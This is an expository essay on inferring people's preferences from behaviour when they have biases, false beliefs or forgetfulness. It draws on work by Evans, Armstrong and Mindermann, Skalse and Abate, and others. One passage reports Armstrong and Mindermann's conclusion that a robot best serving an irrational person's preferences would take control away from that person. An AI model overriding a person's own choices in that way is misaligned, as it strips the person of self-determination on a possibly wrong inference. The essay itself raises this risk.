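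Now suppose there is a noodle shop along Beth's longer route, and it is closed. She may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and carried on to the café. The method infers her beliefs and preferences together. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, her route is most plausible if she loves noodles, but if she thought it was closed, the route is equally plausible whatever she thinks of noodles. Her route is therefore evidence of a preference only when combined with an assumption about what she believed. An assistant that credits Beth with strong self-control will keep planning routes that avoid donuts, even though she may only have needed to know the noodle shop's opening hours.

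### Two donuts and a detour

In one example, a person is observed three times, and twice ends up at the donut shop and once takes Beth's detour to the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues report that their model assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. This probability rises if the researcher assumes that very noisy choosers are rare.

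A simpler calculation, using invented numbers, shows how one detour can outweigh two donuts. It considers three possible people, with a fixed chance of each action.

| Possible person | Chance of stopping for a donut | Chance of taking the detour | Likelihood of two donut stops and one detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405 |
| Tempted café lover | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
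| Untempted café lover | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005 |

A donut lover is the most likely to stop for donuts but has almost no reason to take the detour. An untempted café lover would hardly ever stop for a donut. Only a tempted café lover is reasonably likely to do both. If the three are equally probable beforehand, the probability that the person is a donut lover is 0.0405 divided by the sum of the three likelihoods, 0.221, which is 18 per cent.

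If the designer leaves the tempted café lover out of the model, the algorithm infers from the same evidence that the person is a donut lover, with a probability of 99 per cent. The probability is this high because the only other explanation in the model fits the evidence very badly. It does not measure how well a love of donuts explains the detour.

The prior matters almost as much. Suppose the designer includes the tempted café lover but gives that explanation a prior of only 5 per cent and splits the rest equally between the other two. The probability that the person prefers donuts is then 68 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent for the tempted café lover, the person is equally likely to prefer donuts or the café. The equal priors favoured the café, since two of the three possible people like it, so it started with a two-thirds probability. If the designer instead gives donuts and the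 café half each, and splits the café's half evenly between its two types, the donut lover's probability rises from 18 to 31 per cent.

An interpreter's conclusion that someone "really" prefers the café therefore depends partly on how common the designer thought temptation was. Leaving temptation out would be worse, because that amounts to a prior of zero, which is much harder to defend than 5 or 10 per cent. But the designer should base the prior on evidence about how people behave and check whether the conclusion holds under a different prior.

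### How the model compared with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested the method by asking people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier episodes suggesting a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations, including wanting variety and liking a long walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. This shows that people readily use temptation to explain a lapse, but not that they can infer the preference, because the earlier episodes had already suggested it.

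In another experiment, people saw no earlier episodes and weren't told whether the walker knew which shops were open. They wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The model and the judges agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. For example, some people thought that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop, or that she liked the other branch better. The model ranked temptation lower because temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of utilities, such as 10.5 to 18 in the example above. The method therefore doesn't infer weak will whenever it could explain a choice.

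In the last experiment, 50 people saw the two donut visits and the detour. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent, plus or minus 7, thought the person preferred the café, and they describe this as a majority that agrees with the model's 59 per cent. But the interval of 47 to 61 per cent includes an even split. It may also be too narrow, since the usual formula for 50 people answering one yes-or-no question gives about plus or minus 14. The result is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café. It is still evidence against people simply counting visits, because then nearly everyone should have said donuts.

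All three experiments tested the model against other people's judgment. Alice and Beth are only paths on a grid, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they name finding a different standard as a priority for further work. They are right to, because human judges also interpret people charitably. The model's equations don't make donuts more tempting than salad. A useful test would swap the signs on the shops, so that the person twice ends up at the vegetarian café and once takes a long detour to reach the donuts. The model should then conclude that the person prefers donuts and keeps giving in to salad. Many human judges would probably find that absurd, and if so, part of the judges' agreement with the model in the original experiments came from their views about healthy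 eating.

### Users who forget or have the facts wrong

Later researchers have replaced the fixed false belief with one that changes as the person acts. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who plan well from faulty memories. Their simulated user must look at an object in one room of a T-shaped maze, then walk to the arm that holds the same object. At every step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting each remembered sighting. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. A user with a 40 per cent chance of forgetting lingers to collect more sightings, and one with a 70 per cent chance sets off, forgets and goes back to check. A user who immediately forgets everything skips the room and guesses.

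Users who linger or turn back may have forgotten something, but an observer who assumed a good memory might think they enjoy the room. To account for forgetting, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm keeps several guesses about the rate of forgetting and, for each one, several guesses about what the user currently remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. Different rates can produce similar moves, so in one run it could not at first distinguish 40 from 60 per cent, but it then settled on the correct 40. After 45 steps, its error had fallen by 90 per cent on average.

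This improves on the 2016 method in speed and the kind of help it allows. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or suggest a move, with a larger penalty for more intrusive help. It learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, to remind moderately forgetful users shortly before they had to turn, and to suggest moves to those who would forget a reminder immediately. A reminder corrects the user's belief but leaves the choice to them. However, the simulated users forgot in exactly the way the algorithm assumed, and the assistant already knew which arm was correct. The experiment shows that an interpreter can estimate a known kind of forgetfulness from little data when the goal is already known.

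*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) addresses the case where a person's goal and beliefs are both unknown. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and has to choose between two short walks for it. She picks the one that ends at the left-hand wall because she wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. An interpreter who assumes that she knows the layout will conclude that she wants the robot at the wall. Marklund and Van Roy score each walk by the reward collected along it plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow from its end point. Her false belief then affects only the estimate, not the reward.

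They tested the method on two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The two made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. It learned faster when both walks in a comparison ended on the same square, because the person's estimate of the future was then the same for both and canceled out. Anyone who asks real people for comparisons can do the same by offering options that leave the person in the same position afterwards. The method doesn't cover temptation, since it adds up rewards without giving extra weight to the present.

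Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people look ahead indefinitely. The new method assumes that they look ahead a limited number of steps, which varies with the situation. It predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8 per cent of the drivers', compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for the standard method.

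The estimates of what people wanted changed much less. The rewards inferred by the two methods had correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. The standard method may already have had the rewards roughly right, or both methods may share an error. Kim and colleagues have no independent measure of the participants' aims to show which is true. Better prediction is weak evidence that an interpreter has understood what someone wants, because a program that imitated the participants without inferring any reward predicted them better than either method did, at 68.9 per cent for pedestrians and 79.4 per cent for drivers.

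False beliefs also affect what people ask for. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined real coding sessions and judged about 47 per cent of users' instructions incomplete or wrong for the underlying task. The AI agents noticed and adapted in only 19 per cent of those cases. In a typical example, a program reports a missing package and the user asks the agent to reinstall it, but the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. Reinstalling the package would change nothing, and the user clearly wants a working program.

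Ruan and colleagues built 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a false belief. Instructing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to infer the user's belief and background before answering raised its average solution score by 13 points out of 100. But in scenarios about personal preferences, the same instruction lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 32 to 27. When Sonnet 5 could also read ten turns of earlier conversation, it scored 76, which suggests that evidence about the particular user helped far more than a general instruction to look for a misunderstanding.

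### Explaining away a real love of donuts

Every scenario in *BASIS* contains a false belief, so its scores don't penalize a model for suspecting one, even though real users are often right. Ruan and colleagues did measure the effect of a wrong diagnosis by giving models beliefs and backgrounds taken at random from other scenarios. Average solution scores fell for every model they tested.

The same danger grows as researchers model more biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds limited attention, and tests the inference on artificially generated behaviour in real driving scenarios. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, and whose early choices may be only experiments. In slides for a talk, Evans and colleagues describe a hiker who judges a dangerous climb by imagining a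 few ways it might go. If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent and he imagines ten outcomes, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them is a disaster. An interpreter that can attribute his choice to this bias need not conclude that he accepts the risk. But a mountaineer who knows the risk and accepts it for the view would make the same climb.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Walter eats donuts ten days running. Using the probabilities in the table, a donut lover would do this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and the tempted café lover with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. With equal priors, the interpreter is 98 per cent sure that Walter loves donuts. Now suppose the designer also allows for severe temptation, under which a café lover stops for a donut 90 per cent of the time. This explains the ten days exactly as well as a love of donuts. So do four other mistakes,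 if they lead to donuts just as often: falsely believing that the café has closed, forgetting that it exists, never noticing its sign, and being unable to plan more than one step ahead. If the interpreter chooses between these five mistakes and a love of donuts, with equal priors, the love of donuts gets a probability of one sixth, or 17 per cent, however many donuts Walter eats.

The designer can prevent part of this by setting a prior for each aim before dividing it among biases. If the prior that Walter loves donuts is 50 per cent and the five mistakes share the other half, adding a sixth mistake leaves that prior unchanged. The priors for the mistakes should also come from evidence that people make them, as Thagard and Nisbett's rule for diagnosing errors requires. Neither step lets the interpreter learn more from Walter's ten donuts, because the remaining explanations predict them equally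 well.

It helps more to look for a situation in which the explanations predict different choices. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) develops this idea for estimating the limits on people's planning. For the person with two donut stops and a detour, one such situation might be ordering lunch the day before, when no donut is within reach. Suppose a donut lover would then order donuts 90 per cent of the time and either kind of café lover 10 per cent of the time. One advance order of donuts raises the probability that the person is a donut lover from 18 to 67 per cent, and a second raises it to 95. A first order from the café would instead lower it from 18 to about 2. Such orders aren't conclusive, since Carrera and colleagues found that many gym members had misjudged the commitments they signed up to. But unlike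 more of the same lunchtimes, they give a person who really loves donuts a chance to show it.

An interpreter can also wait before correcting a suspected mistake. *MindHelper* (2026) sets robots the task of correcting people's false beliefs only when those beliefs get in the way. The robot infers that David is wrong about where an apple is, but it doesn't intervene until he has looked there and failed to find it. It then fetches the apple from the refrigerator. The same restraint suits an interpreter who suspects that Walter has forgotten the café. Mentioning once that the café is open would correct the mistake if there is one, and if Walter still goes for a donut, forgetfulness no longer explains his choice well.

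## Knowing what behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an algorithm can't work out both a person's aims and their mistakes from behaviour, however much data it has, unless it starts with assumptions about them. Later theorems show that behaviour doesn't fully determine the person's aims even when the interpreter knows exactly how the person plans. To identify those aims, an interpreter also needs evidence or assumptions that don't come from watching the person choose.

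### Any aim fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy, so a planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. In their proof, the interpreter already knows the whole policy and can learn nothing more by watching. Even then, for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner that returns π when given *R*. They prove this by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

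Suppose Priya can practise the cello or watch television after dinner, and always watches television. She may prefer television, or she may want to play well but keep putting off practice. Armstrong and Mindermann give three stranger explanations that fit her behaviour equally well. An *indifferent* planner returns "watch television" whatever the rewards are, and the rewards are all zero. A *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever Priya does and 0 to everything else. An *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

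| Planner | Value of television | Value of practice | Regret each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 1 |

*Regret* is the reward Priya loses by not acting in the best way. Under the anti-greedy explanation, she watches television because she hates it, so a helpful assistant would get rid of the set. Under the indifferent explanation, it doesn't matter what the assistant does.

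The greedy explanation takes charity to its limit. Its reward function counts whatever Priya does as what she wanted, so her regret is zero in every situation. If she puts salt in her tea, thinking it is sugar, then salt in her tea has a reward of 1. This is Thagard and Nisbett's level 5, never judging people irrational. An assistant that accepted this explanation could never find a mistake to correct.

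Being cautious doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an assistant chooses between two ways for Priya to spend each evening, and either could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The worst possible regret is 2, from arranging something worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1. If the assistant tosses a coin each evening, its expected regret in the worst case is 1, and no rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an ignorant agent does, some reward function gives it at least half of the maximum regret.

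Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change anyone's preferences. An interpreter who knows that a person plans perfectly can narrow down the rewards by watching them in more settings, but this may not help when the planner is unknown, because the indifferent planner fits the behaviour in every setting.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

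Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, and the three explanations of Priya look contrived. But they are very simple by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use, *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Anyone with a program for a planner and reward function that explain Priya can produce her policy by adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the rewards. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
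2. Anyone with a program for the policy can produce each contrived explanation by adding a few lines. The greedy one needs a rule that gives 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and a search for the largest number.
3. The contrived explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A similar argument applies to opposite aims. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Any sensible account of Priya then has a counterpart of nearly the same length in which she has the opposite aims and always plans against them.

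These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the program for the true explanation is the single character "0" and the program for every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the conversions in their argument add at most *c* bits to a program, for some small *c*. Ordinary languages probably qualify, but how to define a reasonable language in general is an open question.

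Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. A sensible account has to say how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, influence what they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of a real person would have to include many such details. It would also depend on judgements about rationality that differ between people. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that derives people's aims from their behaviour, but they have not found one that others accept.

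This informal part matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If *c* is 10, the proofs alone would allow the sensible explanation to be about a thousand times (2¹⁰ = 1,024) as probable as a contrived one. The informal argument makes this unlikely, since the details of a real person's biases would surely take far more than ten bits to write down.

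Other measures of simplicity don't single out the sensible explanation either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time makes little difference. Preferring a simple reward function favours the indifferent explanation, and preferring a simple planner favours the greedy one. A contrived explanation can also satisfy a requirement that the planner and reward function be equally complex, by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

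### The assumptions people share

People still recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as rational or valuable that observation alone cannot supply. Examples might be that people rarely seek out pain for its own sake, and that a calm choice is better evidence of someone's aims than a panicked one. The list of possible biases in Evans and colleagues' method is also a normative assumption.

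Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. The odds against that are 989 to 1, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money, and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he has the tens. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but a sensible player with either one would call.

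An interpreter who could read Alice's thinking as a program could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the interpreter would have to know which parts of the program stand for cards and which for Bob, and that is hard to work out in a human brain. Most observers would instead wait for a hand in which Alice knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works in practice, but point out that observers rely on many normative assumptions to interpret that hand too.

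People only partly agree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people break the rules of expected utility. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values, so an interpreter can't get a neutral answer just by asking them.

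Suppose an assistant decides that practice is worth 1 to Priya and television 0.5, and that she watches television instead out of weakness of will. By its own calculation, making her practise would gain her 0.5 every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They acknowledge that their model does not yet account for self-determination. If the assistant is wrong about how much Priya values practising the cello, she loses both her television and her choice of how to spend the evening.

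### When the interpreter already knows the bias

Skalse and Abate prove that knowing the planner isn't enough to work out what a consistent version of a person would do, so the problem would remain even if psychologists could measure the person's bias so accurately that the interpreter no longer had to guess the planner.

Suppose Leo can go out on Friday night or stay in, and staying in is worth 0. He discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, so a reward one day away counts half as much to him as an immediate one. His interpreter knows this and how noisy his choices are, and it has watched him for an unlimited number of weekends. Two sets of rewards fit the choices it has seen. In the first, going out is worth 5, but the resulting hangover makes getting up on Saturday morning worth −8 and staying in bed worth −9. In the second, going out is worth 1, getting up is worth 0, and staying in bed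 is worth −1.

| Leo's rewards | Night out | Getting up on Saturday | Value of going out, as Leo sees it on Friday | Value without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hangovers | 5 | −8 | 5 − 8/2 = 1 | −3 |
| Without hangovers | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0/2 = 1 | 1 |

Under noisy rationality, choices depend only on the differences between the options available at the time. With α = 1, both versions of Leo go out on 73 per cent of Fridays, and after a night out both get up 73 per cent of the time. But a consistent Leo who cared equally about both days would stay in if he got hangovers and go out if he didn't.

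Skalse and Abate use the same construction in their proof. Here *d*(*t*) is the weight the person gives a reward *t* steps away. They choose a situation that the person's actions make more or less likely, add *x* to every reward for entering it, and subtract *x*/*d*(1) from every reward for leaving it. In Leo's case *x* is −4 and *d*(1) is 1/2. The changes cancel out when the person is deciding whether to enter, and they shift every option equally once the person is there. For someone who weights the next step by γ instead, the changes add *x*(1 − γ/*d*(1)) to the value of entering, which is zero only if γ equals *d*(1).

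They also describe the full extent of the ambiguity. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value a person in situation *s* sees in action *a*, including the discounted rewards that follow. For naive and sophisticated planners with noise, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ can be any function of the situation alone. Exponential discounters leave a similar ambiguity, but it is harmless if the interpreter plans with the same discount factor γ, because the best plan does not change.

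The main result concerns two people with the same reward function *R* but different discount functions, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Let *f*(*R*) be the behaviour of the first person, whom we observe, and *g*(*R*) the behaviour of the second. If *d*₁(1) ≠ *d*₂(1), then for every reward function *R*₁ there is another, *R*₂, such that *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) but *g*(*R*₁) ≠ *g*(*R*₂). Likewise, if *d*₁(1) ≠ γ, some *R*₂ fits the observed behaviour as well as *R*₁ does but gives a different best plan for an exponential discounter with discount factor γ.

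The result holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated planners if the sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps and the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one later situation. Nearly every realistic problem with an end meets the second condition. If the two discount functions match for the next step and differ only later, Skalse and Abate prove the result only for some environments.

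This seriously limits anyone who wants to act for an idealized principal. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour a long-run view of what would be best for someone like Leo, or like Dana at the gym, which leaves out the extra weight on the present. What would be best depends on *g*, but watching the person reveals only *f*. An interpreter who says what a consistent Leo would want is therefore assuming something about his Saturdays that his behaviour doesn't reveal.

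The theorems show that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. Most people would guess that Leo gets hangovers, but they would base this on what they know about alcohol, not on his choices. The ambiguity also matters less when the bias is mild. If *k* were 0.1, the same *x* of −4 would change the long-run value of going out by 0.4, compared with 4 for Leo. An interpreter who knows roughly how large the rewards can be may then be able to ignore the ambiguity.

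### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and look for the weakest assumptions that get around it. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the interpreter knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

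Researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated people walking around a 14 by 14 grid, in which seven squares carried rewards. The twelve kinds of people included naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident planners, with and without noise. The researchers scored each method by planning with the rewards it had inferred and measuring the share of the available reward this earned. A method that assumed perfect planning earned 67 per cent on average, and one that assumed noisy rationality earned 80 per cent. Learning the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards raised this to 90 per cent. With no known rewards, a network that was first trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted to the data earned 86 per cent, compared with 3 per cent without that initial training.

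In the last case, the network was given no assumption that people usually pursue what they want, and it failed to infer the person's rewards in much the way the theorem predicts. Yet when the simulated person was a perfect planner, this network correctly predicted 72 per cent of actions in new layouts, more than any other version. The network that started from an assumption of rationality predicted 64 per cent, but the rewards it inferred were far more useful. An engineer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

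Shah and colleagues think the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for people who choose without noise. For example, an exact planner that assumed people plan soundly earned 96 per cent with naive planners, compared with 91 for the network that had seen known rewards. But the exact planner earned only 9 per cent with people who planned soundly and chose noisily, and it averaged 72 over all twelve kinds of people. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with known human biases, which seems right for the people an assistant is likely to meet, since their choices are noisy.

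### When a bias helps and when it misleads

A bias can reveal a person's aims if the interpreter models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. A far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the preferences were, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about them from watching. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cared less merged normally. Watching the most short-sighted driver gave the algorithm about half the information it needed to identify the preferences. In the same way, Alice's stop for a donut on her way to the café limited how much she could like the donut or the café.

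The same bias misleads an interpreter who doesn't account for it. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm that treated a biased person as noisily rational could end up further from the truth than one that ignored the behaviour altogether. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see a large one further off. An interpreter who assumes they can see both will conclude that the large reward isn't worth much more to them. Approximate models of the bias often helped. Knowing its type but not its strength was frequently enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality.

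Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an inference. Asking real people for their aims would have required assumptions about which biases affected the answers. Their results therefore show how much a correct model of bias helps, but not how to tell whether a model is correct.

Every model of how a person's preferences produce their behaviour will also be partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) observes that a complete account would answer many of the main questions of psychology. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions can vary continuously, a person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount can lead an algorithm that infers rewards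 from behaviour to a very wrong reward function. This is a worst case, and it requires the person to depart from the model in exactly the actions the algorithm is given.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person. The proof requires, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. They tested this with ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the algorithm had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the model from a near-perfect pilot to one more like the real players, the algorithm's estimate steadily improved. The test is encouraging about small errors,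 but the researchers had assumed that a correct model of the person would leave only one possible reward function, which isn't true of Leo.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found further gaps between standard models and real choices. Someone who is still discovering their tastes, such as a viewer trying out kinds of film, eventually settles on a favourite. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if an interpreter knows only that the person's average losses shrink to zero, it can reliably learn the favourite but not how much the person values everything else. If the viewer's choices stay noisy in a known way, the interpreter can learn the other values too, because the viewer keeps choosing near-favourites more often than disliked films. Behaviour also doesn't fully reveal an agent's beliefs, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far this limits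 predictions of its actions in new situations.

Developers of language models usually fit people's choices between pairs of answers with the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability of choosing A over B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), which is noisy rationality with two options. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) works out when such scores can represent people's actual choices. They can't if people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time. A's score would have to be 1 higher than B's, B's 1 higher than C's, and C's 1 higher than A's, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which implies that people have no preference between them.

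Pooling different people's choices can produce the same false indifference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between pairs cannot reveal hidden types of people, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers. If half of a group ranks a blunt answer first, a plain one second and a gentle one third, and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits the group evenly. Every pair also splits evenly in a second group where half ranks them blunt, gentle, plain and the other half the reverse. The plain answer is a good compromise for the first group and the gentle answer for the second, but comparing pairs gives identical results for both groups.

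*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people, and designing the screens where they compare options, so that their choices follow the model the algorithm assumes. This may produce cleaner data when everyone agrees on the goal of the task. But when the purpose is to find out what people want, it could also remove the differences the interpreter needs to see.

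### Evidence from outside the original choices

Leo's interpreter could ask him on Saturday whether the night was worth it. If he complains of a headache, the version in which he gets hangovers becomes much more likely. This assumes that Leo is sincere, that he understands his own experience, and that his view on Saturday deserves at least as much weight as his view on Friday. Formally, a complaint is just another action, so a suitably odd planner could produce complaints about hangovers Leo never has. Taking people at their word is therefore a normative assumption, though usually a good one. It is a separate test to see whether Leo would stand by his answer after thinking it over.

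Corrections are also evidence of what a person wants. Suppose an assistant books Leo a taxi home for eleven o'clock and he cancels it. The cancellation shows that he noticed the booking and didn't want it at that moment. To treat it as his settled aim, the assistant must assume that the bias it suspects in his behaviour didn't affect the cancellation too, which is doubtful at eleven on a Friday night. If on a Tuesday he deletes the standing instruction to book the taxi, that is better evidence of his settled aim. People can only correct actions they notice and feel able to object to, so an assistant can't conclude much from silence.

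Choices in new settings, like lunches ordered a day ahead, can separate explanations that the old settings could not. Suppose Leo has to decide on Thursday whether to commit himself to going out on Friday. Valued on Thursday, going out is worth 5/2 − 8/3, or about −0.17, if he gets hangovers, and 0.5 if he doesn't. With α = 1 he would commit 46 per cent of the time if he gets hangovers and 62 per cent if he doesn't, so the interpreter would need to observe many Thursdays to be confident which is true. The inference also assumes that Leo enjoys a promised night out as much as a spontaneous one. Without that assumption, Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to the Thursday and Friday choices together, and another reward function fits both.

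*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof about inverse reinforcement learning with a given planner. The proof shows that if actions lead to outcomes in sufficiently different ways across the observed settings, the interpreter can plan well in a new setting without completely identifying the rewards.

Tasks with known goals provide evidence about the planner. An interpreter could watch Leo play a game with a printed scoring system, measure how impatient he is, and use that estimate to interpret his weekends. This assumes that he is playing for points, unlike the father who loses at chess to please his daughter, and that he is equally impatient in games and in life. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant bias very strong, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

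These kinds of evidence are worth combining because they tend to fail for different reasons. Politeness may affect what Leo tells a friend on Saturday but has little to do with what he books alone on Thursday. If both suggest hangovers, an interpreter who rejects that explanation has to assume two separate errors. If they conflict, the assistant can tell Leo what it has noticed and leave Friday's plans to him.

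## Telling an odd preference from a mistake

An odd choice is a mistake only if it goes against something the person cares about. When two of a person's choices contradict each other, the contradiction doesn't show which one was wrong. The best evidence is what people do once they know the facts, can see their choices side by side and have had time to reconsider. An interpreter has to use this evidence carefully, because reconsidering can also create a new preference.

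*Preference purification* is the attempt to work out which preferences a person would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Many behavioural economists use these purified preferences to judge what is good for people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, recommend "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. They want nudges to make people better off by those people's own judgement. They call a decision bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

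Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that this works in simple cases. Energy suppliers sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often miss the cheapest one. Nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so an interpreter can safely call that a mistake. An experiment with coffee mugs is harder to judge. Students who were given a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

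### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a harder case in the early 1950s. It consists of two choices:

- Option A is $1 million for certain. Option B is a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- Option C is an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Option D is a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Both otherwise pay nothing.

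Many people choose A and D, but preferring both is inconsistent. Suppose winning nothing is worth 0 to someone, $1 million is worth 1, and $5 million is worth *v*. Option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0.10*v* + 0.89, so someone who maximises expected utility prefers A only if *v* is below 1.1. Option C is worth 0.11 and option D is worth 0.10*v*, so the same person prefers D only if *v* is above 1.1. No value of *v* meets both conditions. A cautious person with a *v* of 1.05 should choose A and C, and a bolder one with a *v* of 1.3 should choose B and D.

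The conflict is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prizes.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so only the first eleven tickets can make a difference. For those eleven, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Anyone who chooses A and D therefore breaks the *sure-thing principle*, the rule that people should ignore outcomes their options share.

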